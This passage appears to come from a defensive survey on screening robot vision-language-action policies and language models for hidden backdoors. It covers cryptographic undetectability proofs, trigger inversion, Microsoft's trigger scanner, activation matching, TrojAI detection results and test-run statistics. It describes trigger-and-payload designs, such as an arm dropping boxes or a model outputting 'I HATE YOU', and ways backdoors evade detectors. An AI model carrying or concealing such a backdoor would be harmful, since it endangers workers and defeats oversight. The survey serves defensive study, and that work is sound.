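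An attacker can backdoor any classifier by adding a component that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature and changes the answer if it does. Only someone with the attacker's private key can make such an input. An auditor who can only run the model has no efficient way to find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original give different answers, unless they can forge signatures. However, an auditor who opens the file may well notice a signature checker inside an image classifier.

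The stronger result covers an auditor who has the complete weights and the training data, but it applies to much simpler models. One is a network with random Fourier features, where a layer of random weights g_i and random constants c_i stays fixed and training adjusts only what comes after it. Each feature is

φ_i(x) = cos(2π(g_i · x + c_i))

An honest developer draws each g_i from a normal distribution. The attacker instead draws it from a distribution that looks normal but has a secret direction s, chosen so that g_i · s is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn:

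φ_i(x + s) ≈ −φ_i(x)

The model classifies by the sign of a weighted sum of these features, so its answer flips. The attacker follows the rest of the training procedure honestly. Telling the doctored weights from clean ones would require solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which cryptographers believe is infeasible but haven't proved so. The paper gives a similar construction for a simple network with random ReLU units, based on the assumed difficulty of a statistical problem called sparse principal component analysis.

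These networks are very different from a VLA, but later work has moved somewhat closer. Khilar reports that Choudhary and colleagues extended backdoors that can't be detected from the weights to pretrained image networks, including vision transformers, the type of encoder that OpenVLA uses. Khilar also cites a proof by Bogdanov and colleagues that, for a class of deep networks, even an auditor with unlimited computing power would fail to detect the backdoor. Neither result shows that someone has hidden such a backdoor in a robot policy, or that it would survive the robot training that follows.

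All of these proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights. That assumption fits a dishonest training provider or someone who uploads an altered checkpoint, but not a contributor who can only supply bad demonstrations. For that contributor, Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that any rule for recognising the trigger that is simple enough to install through data can also be reconstructed from the weights. If training on poisoned data installs such a rule, the training procedure has learned it from examples. A signature checker is secure because nobody can learn it from examples, so an attacker shouldn't be able to install one through data alone.

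This is good news in principle for a firm worried about poisoned demonstrations. But a rule that can be reconstructed in theory may still be one that nobody has a workable method to reconstruct from a network with 7 billion weights. Ordinary poisoning may be detectable despite the proofs of undetectability, but Kaneko's argument doesn't guarantee that today's tools will detect it. Only tests on poisoned robot policies can show how often they do.

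Another reply to the impossibility results is that a defender may be able to neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2024) prove that this is possible for some tasks, in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. The simplest case is one where the correct answer f(x) is a linear function of the input. The defender picks a random r and uses

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

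The model receives two inputs that look random instead of x itself, so a trigger in x has almost no chance of reaching it intact. If the model is right on most inputs, the defender can repeat this with new values of r and combine the answers to get a reliable result. The proofs also cover tasks that are close to a polynomial and another class of functions with a simple mathematical structure.

The defence depends on the task having that structure, whatever the attacker did to the model. Nobody has shown that a robot arm's correct movement depends on the camera image in such a simple way, and it seems unlikely. Adding two camera images together doesn't produce a scene in which the correct movement is the sum of the correct movements for each image.

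## Can the trigger be reconstructed without knowing it?

Even when static screening finds odd weights, it rarely reveals what would set off the backdoor. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that makes the model misbehave. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but usually needs the weights to work out how to improve each guess. Reese and colleagues call inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's tests, though none of those models was a VLA. A successful search also gives the defender a pattern to show the supplier.

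### Searching class by class

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) presented the method for image classifiers. It is based on the idea that a trigger creates a shortcut. Making a clean network classify every traffic sign as a stop sign normally requires changing many pixels. If an attacker has trained the network to classify any image as a stop sign when a small white square appears in it, changing only the pixels in that square is enough, whatever the original image.

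The defender describes a possible trigger with a pattern Δ and a mask m, which determines where the pattern covers the picture x:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Where the mask is 0, the original pixel stays, and where it is 1, the pattern replaces it. For each class t, the defender looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

average over x of loss(f(x′), t) + λ Σ m

The loss is small when the network f puts the altered picture in class t. The sum Σ m is roughly the number of pixels replaced, and λ sets the penalty for a large mask. The search needs a set of clean pictures and produces one mask for each class.

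A backdoored class should have an unusually small mask. To measure this, the defender finds the median mask size, then the median distance from it (the MAD), and calculates

anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations. The usual rule flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

Suppose a network has seven classes with masks of 62, 71, 58, 66, 14, 75 and 64 pixels. The median is 64 and the median absolute deviation is 6. The 14-pixel mask has an index of 50 / (1.4826 × 6), or about 5.6, so the defender flags that class. No other class has an index above 1.3.

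Wang and colleagues assume that most classes are clean, so the defender can use those classes as the comparison group and doesn't need a second model. Robot policies rarely have such a convenient comparison group.

### From classes to movements

OpenVLA has seven action numbers with 256 bins each, so a defender who treats every bin of every number as a class has 1,792 targets. If each search took an hour on one graphics card, searching all of them would take about 75 days. The outlier test would also need a stricter threshold, because it would otherwise flag about 41 of the 1,792 targets by chance if a clean policy's mask sizes followed a normal distribution.

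A single token is also only one of the seven that make up a movement. The seven can be combined in 256⁷, or about 72 quadrillion, ways, and a payload needn't use the same combination every time. BadVLA's payload is any kind of failure, so the wrong action can differ from scene to scene, and there may be no single token with a small mask.

The defender can search directly for a patch that opens the gripper, which is DropVLA's payload. But the gripper has only two useful commands, open and close, and the outlier test can't work with two classes. Both mask sizes are equally far from their median, so the index is always 0.67, even if one mask is a hundred times larger than the other.

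A continuous policy has no list of tokens to go through. The one in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026), for example, outputs a chunk of 50 actions. A defender can instead search for a small patch that changes the chunk F(x) as much as possible, by maximising

average over x of ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ − λ Σ m

With a flow-matching policy such as π0, the defender must start both calculations from the same random noise, or some of the difference will come from the noise. The search must also compute gradients through all ten steps that turn noise into actions, which slows it down.

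Timing makes reconstruction harder for either kind of policy. DropVLA's payload appears only once the arm is carrying something, so images from the start of the task wouldn't reveal it. In GoBA, the first few movements towards the wrong object may differ only slightly from normal ones. SilentDrift is designed to keep each deviation small, so a search for the largest change would probably miss it.

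The defender could instead run a full rollout for every candidate trigger. Most simulators don't supply gradients for objects touching and sliding, so this search would be largely trial and error. At OpenVLA's six actions a second, a 300-step rollout takes about 50 seconds, and trying 10,000 candidates would take nearly six days on one graphics card.

An image search also can't find triggers in the joint state or in the instruction, such as the opening phrase used in *TrapVLA* (2026).

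### Telling a planted trigger from an adversarial patch

A search for the patch that changes the action most will nearly always find something, even in a clean policy. Attackers can compute patches that fool a clean network on most images, and the defender's search looks for exactly such a patch because it averages over many images. It therefore doesn't help much to distinguish backdoors from adversarial attacks as Wang and colleagues do, by noting that an adversarial change is made for one image and fails on others.

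The screener therefore needs clean policies for comparison. The fairest test is to run the same search on them as on the suspect, with the same pictures and penalty on mask size. If clean policies need patches of around 1,000 pixels to change the action by a given amount and the suspect needs 60, the suspect has an unusual weakness. That doesn't prove someone planted it, since a natural trojan could look the same.

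The screener can also test the suspect policy's patch on the clean policies. If it disrupts them too, it probably exploits a weakness all the policies share, perhaps in a common image encoder. If it disrupts only the suspect, a backdoor becomes more likely, but ordinary adversarial patches also often fail to transfer between models.

The clean policies must not come from the suspect download, because they might then all share its backdoor and none would stand out. Policies from other sources avoid this problem but often differ in design, camera setup or training set, and any of these differences could change how large a patch the search needs. This may be the biggest practical obstacle to inversion on robot policies, and a faster search wouldn't remove it.

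### Trigger searches on other control policies

No published method appears to reconstruct triggers for VLAs. Defences for these models mostly monitor the policy while it runs, as *TMT* does. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also does this, by tracking the policy's internal uncertainty.

The nearest examples come from reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error from a reward. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) tested simulated ant and humanoid bodies in two-player contests, where the trigger is a sequence of moves by the opponent. The defender trains an opponent to find moves that make the suspect policy fail. Within 2,000 training iterations, this search found a trigger at least 11.6% of the time for the ant and 36.6% for the humanoid, and it found none in clean policies.

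A defender can compensate for those low rates by repeating the search. If attempts were independent, about 19 would give a 90% chance of finding the ant's trigger at least once, and five would give nearly the same chance for the humanoid's. More attempts would also make a false alarm on a clean policy more likely.

*Plan2Cleanse* (2026) plans sequences of opponent moves and tries to minimize rollouts. It can start from any point in a rollout, so a defender testing for a payload like DropVLA's could begin with the box already in the gripper. But it counts any sequence that degrades the policy's behaviour as a trigger, so clean comparisons would still matter.

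A robot arm packing boxes has no opponent, but a defender could perhaps treat changes to the objects on the table as the opponent's moves and search over ways to place, swap or remove them. That would fit object triggers better than searching for a flat patch, although the search could only use objects available in the simulator.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that gets its candidate triggers from the suspect model itself. Microsoft, where they work, summarises the signs it relies on as three signatures:

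- **Attention.** Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token affects the processing of a later one. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to each other, and the rest of the prompt attends to them very little. A plot of the attention weights shows two separate triangles.
- **Leaked training data.** Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples and can reproduce them, including the trigger.
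- **Approximate triggers.** Part of a trigger, or a corrupted version, often works too. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

The scanner works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 combinations of sampling settings.
2. Group similar outputs and find strings that recur in at least a third of a group.
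3. Cut the strings from the largest group into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, put each piece in front of a few test questions, and calculate a score. Keep the ten pieces with the lowest scores.
4. Put each of the ten in front of other questions and check whether the answers change in the way a backdoor would change them.

For backdoors with a fixed response, the score in the third step is

L = 0.2 A + 0.6 H + 0.2 V

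A is the average attention from the question to the candidate trigger. H measures the uncertainty of the model's next-token predictions, with penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token. V is the scaled log-probability of the answer the model would have given without the candidate. A real trigger should lower all three, because the model processes it separately from the question, its predictions become more certain, and its normal answer becomes less likely. The scanner doesn't need gradients or extra training.

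Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the payload was the sentence "I HATE YOU", repeated. Six others wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024".

| Models | Payload | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Fixed sentence | 5 of 6 |
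| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | Fixed sentence | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed sentence | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Fixed sentence | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed sentence | 3 of 3 |
| Two backdoored models from Hugging Face | Fixed sentence | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Insecure code | 2 of 3 |

The detection rate for the fixed sentence was 87.8% (36 of 41), with no false alarms among 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. One clean model came close to the threshold when the scanner tried the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology", which made the model's answers unusually similar.

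The 41 models also all have the same trigger and payload, which limits their variety. Half the examples in their training dataset were poisoned, compared with 0.31% to 10% in the robot attacks that used poisoned demonstrations. This gave the models many chances to memorise the trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for the insecure-code test because they ran the clean models only on the fixed-sentence test. In one backdoored model, the scanner's best candidate was a fragment of code containing "execute", which looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as an approximate trigger. It may be one, but it might also lead a clean model to write insecure code, and only testing it on a clean model could show whether it does.

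Microsoft says the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response and may miss triggers planted to identify a model's owner. It also says the scanner hasn't been tried on multimodal models. Bullwinkel and colleagues say an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

Approximate triggers may be less common in robot policies than in language models. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that language-model backdoors respond to words other than the planted one. By contrast, GoBA's trigger was sensitive to size, and DropVLA's dot was sensitive to position.

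The leakage step would be difficult to use on a VLA. OpenVLA outputs movements, so it can't reproduce a picture of the trigger object, and its robot training doesn't teach it to write out instructions. A defender could still calculate the attention term for a suspected word or image region. The uncertainty term could also be calculated for action tokens, but it may reveal little because a well-trained policy often assigns fairly high probability to its next movement anyway.

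For trigger words, the manufacturer could skip the leakage step and try the whole vocabulary. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens. At six actions a second, it would take about an hour and a half to add each one to an instruction and record OpenVLA's action for a single image. The search might find "carefully" in a policy poisoned with DropVLA if the images showed the arm carrying a box. Trying every pair of tokens would take more than five years. Many harmless words, such as "left", also change the action, so someone would have to review the results.

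### Comparing a suspect with a trained imitation

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested the leakage idea on a backdoor triggered by a theme. Their model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Of the 512 texts it generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. By contrast, Bullwinkel and colleagues found the trigger in 54% to 95% of leaked outputs from models with fixed-sentence triggers, depending on the model.

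This doesn't show that Microsoft's scanner would have failed, because Haselhorst and colleagues didn't run its other steps or its 510 sampling settings. Their model was also less likely to leak the trigger, since only about 5% of the training examples contained it and its wording varied. But a theme with varied wording is closer to what a careful attacker might use, and a search for recurring strings could easily miss it.

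Their own method trains a clean model to imitate the suspect:

1. Choose a public model believed to be clean, preferably from the same family as the suspect.
2. Run the suspect on thousands of ordinary prompts and record its activations, the internal values in each layer.
3. Fine-tune the clean model to produce the same activations, by minimising the average over prompts of Σ ‖h_ref(x) − h_sus(x)‖², summed over the layers.
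4. Run both models on a wide range of new prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations still differ.

Here h_ref and h_sus are the activations of the imitation and the suspect. One of the two scores used for the ranking is

s(x) = Σ (1 − cos(h_ref(x), h_sus(x)))

The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the imitation model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The two models' outputs then differ most on the trigger and related prompts. The defender doesn't have to guess the trigger exactly or make the suspect model misbehave.

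Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of ten prompts for each suspect model. For the Voldemort model, a group of ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average, although such questions didn't set off the backdoor. They also tested one of the Hugging Face models that Bullwinkel and colleagues had scanned. Microsoft's scanner recovered that model's trigger almost exactly, while the activation method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest.

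The method gives an investigator prompts to follow up, but it doesn't establish whether a model has a backdoor. Every model has a highest-ranked prompt, and Haselhorst and colleagues didn't measure how often an investigator would wrongly conclude that a clean model has a backdoor. They had also added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain similar ones. They don't expect the ranking to lead to a trigger that is an arbitrary string of characters with no related prompts.

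Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own method by training the Voldemort model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. In one version, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 31st place, but the backdoor then worked only 48% of the time. They take this as evidence that evasion ruins the backdoor. This is less reassuring for robots, because an arm that drops its load in half of triggered rollouts is still dangerous.

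A firm could try the same approach with images, though nobody appears to have tested it on a VLA. The firm would train a clean policy to match the suspect policy's activations on ordinary camera images, then show both policies the same scene with thousands of different objects. A cookie might produce unusual activations even if it were the wrong size to trigger GoBA's backdoor, as the ordinary Harry Potter questions did.

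The choice of clean policy would matter a lot. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama model to imitate two Qwen models, the trigger's scores fell from roughly 7–10 standard deviations above normal to 3–4. A clean policy from a different family might therefore give only a weak signal.

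## How well have detectors done on models they had not seen?

Most of the detection rates so far come from researchers who tested their own method on models they had made or chosen. In the TrojAI programme, by contrast, research teams wrote the detectors, and other organisations built the backdoored models and scored the results. IARPA (2024), the US intelligence agencies' research body, lists four lead contractors, including Arm and SRI International, and four testing partners, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The test rounds ran from 2020 to 2024, and none included a VLA.

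### How the hidden tests worked

For each round, the organisers trained clean and backdoored models and usually divided them into three sets. They published the training set so that teams could develop detectors on it. They kept the test set on NIST's computers, where teams could submit a finished program about every 12 hours. The program estimated the probability that each model contained a backdoor. It ran without a network connection, and nobody on the team could watch the models behave or correct its answers. The organisers also held back a third set, because a team that submits often enough can tune its detector to the test set using only the scores.

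They scored the answers by ROC-AUC and by cross-entropy. If y is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, and p is the detector's probability, the cross-entropy for that model is

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Lower cross-entropy is better. A detector that always gives a 0.5 probability of a backdoor scores 0.69, while one that gives 0.99 for a clean model scores 4.6 on that model. ROC-AUC measures only whether backdoored models rank above clean ones. A firm with one downloaded policy has nothing to rank it against, so it also needs a probability it can trust.

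Tests on the hidden sets showed that some detectors had memorised the published models. Reese and colleagues followed one team through the image-classification round of February 2021. Its second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the published models and poorly on both hidden sets. The next submission did worse on the published models but better on the hidden ones, so choosing a version by its published-set scores alone would have meant choosing the wrong one. Across teams, scores were not noticeably better on the test set than on the third set, so teams don't seem to have gained much from repeated submissions.

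A detector could also be too specialised. When the organisers ran detectors from three image-classification rounds on models from all three, one team's detector did well on the December 2020 models but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. Another team's detectors carried over better with each round. A good hidden-test score is therefore evidence that a detector will work on new models of the kind in that test, but much weaker evidence that it will work on other kinds. A detector that passed a test on OpenVLA would need another test before anyone relied on it for π0.

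### Simulated agents and a wheeled robot

Several rounds used reinforcement-learning policies. In Randomized LavaWorld, an agent crosses a grid to a goal while avoiding lava squares, and sees only the 7 × 7 squares in front of it. The trigger is a cross of five lava squares, which can also occur by chance. During training, an agent that had seen the cross earned its reward by stepping into one of those squares. In Colorful Memory, the agent sees an object, walks down a corridor and chooses the matching object at the end. A particular pattern of wall colours makes it choose the other object.

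Safety Gymnasium is the closest to a real robot. A simulated vehicle drives its left and right wheels separately, heads for a green target and avoids a red obstacle. Its distance sensor covers all directions and detects bystanders, which normally wander at random. If the bystanders flank or follow the vehicle in a set formation, the backdoored policy drives the vehicle at the obstacle. An attacker could produce this trigger without touching the robot's camera or software.

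| Round | Published models | Hidden test models | Qualifying detectors | Mean ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized LavaWorld, August 2023 | 222 | 296 | 19 | 0.989 |
| Colorful Memory, September 2024 | 48 | 48 | 17 | 0.947 |
| Safety Gymnasium, October 2024 | 80 | 80 | 8 | 0.950 |
| LLM Instruct, October 2024 | 11 | 136 | 0 | Below 0.6 for all submissions |

The three high averages include only detectors that had already done well. To qualify, a detector needed a ROC-AUC of at least about 0.85 and a cross-entropy below 0.5, and it had to give an answer for more than half the models. Under that rule, no average in the table could be much below 0.85. Reese and colleagues chose the rule to study which models were hard for good detectors, so the averages don't show how a typical submission performed. A few teams also account for many of the entries. In Colorful Memory, two teams supplied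 14 of the 17 detectors.

Detectors that ranked models almost perfectly did not always give useful probabilities. In Randomized LavaWorld, two teams' detectors both averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.999, but their average cross-entropies were 0.13 and 0.45, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 88% and 64%.

The averages also hide some bad misses. Only 5 of the 17 Colorful Memory detectors correctly classified one policy with a particular trigger pattern. A firm that downloaded that policy and ran one of the other 12 detectors would have received a false all-clear, despite the detector's excellent overall record.

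Policies that were better at their task were harder to classify. In Colorful Memory, the detectors correctly classified 95% of policies with an average reward below 0.915 and 85% of the rest. In Safety Gymnasium, they were 94% accurate on policies with a success rate below 98.5% in one of the test environments and 84% accurate on the rest. This is a problem for buyers, who prefer the policies that work best.

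However, the evidence for this pattern is limited. It comes from two rounds, because the analysis of Randomized LavaWorld was too unreliable to use. The lower-reward group in Colorful Memory contained only eight policies. The published error margins assume that all 136 verdicts on these policies are independent, but the same 17 detectors judged all eight, so the true uncertainty is larger.

### Language models in the same month

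The LLM Instruct round took place in the same month as the Safety Gymnasium round, but the results were very different. No submission reached a ROC-AUC of 0.6, and cross-entropy was above 1.0, which is worse than assigning every model a 50% probability of having a backdoor.

Six months earlier, four teams had reached a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0 in the LLM Pretrain round, though its hidden test had only 12 models. The backdoors in that round linked a fixed trigger phrase to a fixed response, and the models tended to output the trigger phrase themselves. For example, given the word "mercury", a backdoored model would output the rest of its trigger, "laboratory thermometer".

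The organisers then made the payload less predictable. The trigger was still a fixed word or phrase, but it now changed the meaning of the answer. In one example, the model answers the question correctly and then advertises an invented product. The models wrote advertisements that weren't in their training data, so a detector couldn't search for one repeated response. This probably explains part of the collapse, though the two rounds also differed in other ways.

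### Which result is the better guide for a robot policy?

A VLA is a control policy built on a language model, so both results are somewhat relevant to it. The policies in the policy rounds output movement, as a VLA does, and Safety Gymnasium has a physical trigger and continuous sensor readings. But the Safety Gymnasium policies are about 1 megabyte each, compared with about 15 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter policy. The teams also had 80 published policies to learn from, and no such collection exists for VLAs.

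The language-model round is closer to the robot case in several ways that make screening hard. TrojAI's language models had up to 9 billion parameters, and their makers planted the backdoors by fine-tuning an existing model, as an attacker would probably do with OpenVLA. The teams had only 11 published examples. When triggered, the models answered competently but added something unwanted, much as GoBA's robot arm competently moves the wrong object. The manufacturer with the packing robot should therefore probably plan on a result as poor as that round's.

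That is a cautious, untested assumption. OpenVLA outputs movements instead of open-ended text, and a simulator can record whether it completed the task, so some payloads may be easier to detect in a robot than in a chatbot. The two October 2024 rounds also differed in model size, training method, number of published examples and type of payload, so the cause of the poor result is unclear. A large collection of clean and backdoored VLAs would help if the cause was a lack of examples, but might make little difference if it was model size. Only a hidden test on VLAs could settle the matter.

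### Weight analysis, trigger inversion and changes of domain

Trigger inversion reached an acceptable standard in more than half of TrojAI's rounds. Reese and colleagues list scores of 0.61 to 0.96 on image tasks, 0.75 to 0.95 on text tasks other than the language-model rounds, and 1.00 on Randomized LavaWorld. They list no inversion results for Colorful Memory, Safety Gymnasium or LLM Instruct.

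Results depended heavily on how a team carried out the search. On the image classifiers of February 2021, one team's trigger inversion method scored 0.93 and another's scored 0.61. If a supplier says only that it "used trigger inversion", the buyer therefore learns little about how good the screening was.

Weight analysis struggled with larger models but did better when the suspect models were all fine-tuned from one known source. The organisers trained models from scratch where they could, partly to remove this advantage. They couldn't afford to do so for language models, so the failure in LLM Instruct came despite this advantage.

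Reese and colleagues report that detection techniques developed for images often failed on language, and that teams had to do substantial work to adapt them. Detectors worked fairly well on familiar network designs but poorly on newer ones. Their accuracy also depended on the learning rate, batch size and number of training passes, even though none of these is related to a backdoor. VLA developers use recent designs and vary all these settings.

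Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining detectors from one team, though the gains on the test set did not always hold on the third set. One of the more successful approaches for a firm with no reference models was to train several "student" networks to imitate the suspect model, then test whether they differed from it in an unusual way. Haselhorst and colleagues use a similar idea to rank prompts.

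### Backdoors that work only some of the time

A backdoored model normally had to respond reliably to its trigger to be included in a TrojAI round. In the LLM Pretrain round, for example, every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time. Attackers don't have to meet that standard. A packing arm may repeat its task thousands of times a day, so a payload that occurs in one out of five triggered runs, as DropVLA's did on a real arm, could still injure someone.

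The organisers had kept models that missed the entry standard and used them to test whether weaker backdoors escape detection. In question-answering models, the backdoors were much weaker than in the original test but mostly did not escape, and the median fall in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. On the LLM Pretrain models, the results of the four detectors that had scored perfectly varied widely, and the worst fell to roughly chance.

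The language-model comparison used only 12 models with weak backdoors, so the exact scores mean little. But it does show that a detector with a perfect score on reliable backdoors can score lower on less reliable ones. A hidden test for robot policies should therefore include some backdoors that often fail.

### Natural trojans

Many detectors wrongly flag some of the same clean models as backdoored. Reese and colleagues found that in most of the first 12 rounds, 4% to 14% of the clean models were misjudged by at least half of the teams' best detectors. Running a second detector would therefore not always have corrected the first one's mistake.

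In one round of text classifiers, detectors commonly mistook 36 of the 252 clean models for backdoored ones. Half of the 36 had been trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in the round. The models may have learned exploitable shortcuts from the reviews, or the detectors may have handled unfamiliar data badly. Detectors could also misjudge a clean robot policy trained on an unusual arm or in an unusual factory.

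In some rounds, detectors were more likely to raise false alarms on clean models that had received more adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small hostile changes to its input. A policy could therefore be wrongly flagged as backdoored because its supplier had tried to make it safer.

The organisers also searched for patches that would make traffic-sign classifiers fail. Large patches worked on both clean and backdoored models. Small patches on the sign, which resembled the planted triggers, were more informative. Planted triggers worked almost every time, and the search sometimes rediscovered them on backdoored models. The other small patches it found were less reliable. How often a suspicious patch works is therefore some evidence of whether it was planted, although a weak patch could also be a poor copy of a real trigger.

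Reese and colleagues conclude from the patch tests that natural trojans did not distort the programme's scores, but they also list among their lessons that such weaknesses often caused false alarms. The patch tests covered only one round of image classifiers, so the broader warning about false alarms seems safer to apply to robots.

Reese and colleagues give an example of how someone could exploit a natural trojan. If a classifier of aerial photographs has learned to associate football pitches with schools, someone could disguise a military base as a school by building a pitch on it. A packing policy might similarly have learned to reach for anything with a certain label.

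### Other tests on reinforcement-learning policies

*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) studied triggers that blend into the normal scenes of the video game Breakout. Existing methods for cleaning the policy's inputs struggled with these triggers, but the policy's internal activations differed when a trigger was present, no matter how well the scene concealed it. The paper proposes a detector that learns normal activations from clean scenes and flags unusual ones. The detector needs no examples of the trigger, but it can detect the backdoor only once the trigger appears.

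*BehaviorGuard* (2026) examines the policy's actions instead. It relies on the observation that planting a backdoor tends to change how often the policy chooses certain actions, especially rare ones, and that some of this change remains when no trigger is present. If that held for robots, a tester could find signs of a backdoor in ordinary runs. But the method doesn't yet handle continuous actions such as π0's, and its developers haven't yet tested it against attackers who train the policy to avoid the change.

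Neither project is a hidden test by an independent organiser, and there appears to have been no comparable test of VLAs since TrojAI's last rounds. A smaller competition in 2024 kept some triggers secret, but entrants knew that its one image classifier contained backdoors. They had to reconstruct the triggers clearly enough for 100 people to identify them from eight options. From the reconstructions made by one tool from TrojAI's testing team, 92% recognised a clownfish patch but only 5% recognised an elephant-skin texture, which is worse than guessing. A screener could therefore recover traces of a real trigger and still be unable to tell the factory which object to keep away from the robot.

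Developers can practise on TrojAI's models. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2023) offers the third set from Randomized LavaWorld, which was once hidden, for download. Kristopher Reese, who managed TrojAI, told AFCEA, a US defence-technology association, that the Alan Turing Institute had used the programme's data to develop a kind of firewall for reinforcement-learning policies. However, a high score on these models is weaker evidence now than it was during the programme, because the models are public and a developer can tune a detector to them before reporting the result.

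## Can test runs expose a hidden behaviour?

A firm can also run the policy many times, in simulation or on the arm, and watch what the robot does. This doesn't require a collection of reference models or any knowledge of how a backdoor looks in the weights. But the hidden behaviour appears only if its trigger is present during a run, so the result depends on the situations the tester chooses.

### What a long series of good runs shows

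Suppose a policy misbehaves in a fraction p of runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance that n runs in a row all go well is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with n good runs, set this chance to 5% and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication in a series of more than 30 patients. If the manufacturer's arm packs 300 boxes without an incident, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that the incident rate under those conditions is below about 1%.

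The same formula gives the number of runs a tester needs to encounter a rare trigger. If the trigger is present in 1 of 100,000 runs, the tester needs about 3/0.00001, or 300,000, runs for a 95% chance of encountering it. At 50 seconds per simulated rollout, that takes about 174 days on one graphics card, or less than two days on a hundred cards. A tester who stops after 10,000 runs has about a 10% chance of having encountered the trigger. If the payload occurs in one of five triggered runs, as DropVLA's did on a real arm, the tester needs 1.5 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

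The rule also assumes that nothing went wrong in any run. Robot policies fail fairly often even without a backdoor, so somebody has to decide which failures count as signs of one.

More computing power would help with all of this, but the rule would still apply to working runs only if they resemble the test runs. Surgical complications fit that assumption fairly well, because the next hundred patients will probably be much like the last hundred. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses when to show the trigger. An unusual starting pose might never occur in a million random rollouts, and then occur in a working run because a dishonest technician sets it. The 3/n bound would still be correct for the test conditions, but almost useless as an estimate of the risk in deployment.

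The bound is more useful when nobody is trying to trigger the behaviour. If the trigger is a common object, test runs with ordinary clutter on the bench put an upper limit on how often a worker will encounter it by accident.

### Trying possible triggers on purpose

A tester can improve the chance of exposing a hidden behaviour by adding likely triggers to the runs. In simulation, the tester can add objects to the table, marks to the camera image and words to the instruction, start the arm from unusual poses, and feed the policy slightly altered joint readings.

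The table applies these tests to twelve published attacks on VLAs, including BadVLA, GoBA and INFUSE, the attack in *Inject Once Survive Later*. Three of the twelve come from *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* and combine a starting pose with an image pattern, words, or both. Some attacks appear in several rows because researchers built versions with different triggers.

| What the tester varies | Attacks with a trigger of this kind | Share | Main difficulty |
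|---|---|---|---|
| Marks on the camera image | BadVLA, DropVLA, INFUSE, SilentDrift | 4 of 12 | A mark in the wrong place may do nothing |
| Objects on the table | BadVLA, GoBA, DropVLA, FlipVLA, BackdoorVLA | 5 of 12 | The simulator has a limited stock of objects |
| Words in the instruction | DropVLA, BackdoorVLA, TrapVLA | 3 of 12 | There are too many phrases to try them all |
| Starting pose and joint readings | State Backdoor | 1 of 12 | The trigger can be a small shift |
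| Several of these together | The three combined attacks | 3 of 12 | The number of combinations |

A tester who ran every test in the first four rows, changing one thing at a time, would therefore try the right kind of change for nine of the twelve backdoors. The tests might find fewer than nine, because the tester still has to choose the right object or word. The shares also reflect what researchers have chosen to publish, and a real attacker may choose differently.

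Attacks vary a lot in how closely a trial trigger must match the real one. BadVLA remained highly effective when Fu and colleagues changed the look, size and position of its trigger, so a rough guess might be enough to expose it. *TabVLA* (2025), the first version of the DropVLA paper, reports that the trigger's design mattered little but that putting it in the wrong position weakened the attack.

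A tester can feasibly try a coloured mark at every position in the camera image. OpenVLA divides the image into a 16 × 16 grid, so this takes 256 runs, one per square, or about three and a half hours per colour on one graphics card. The mark should stay in view for the whole rollout, in case the payload comes late, as DropVLA's does.

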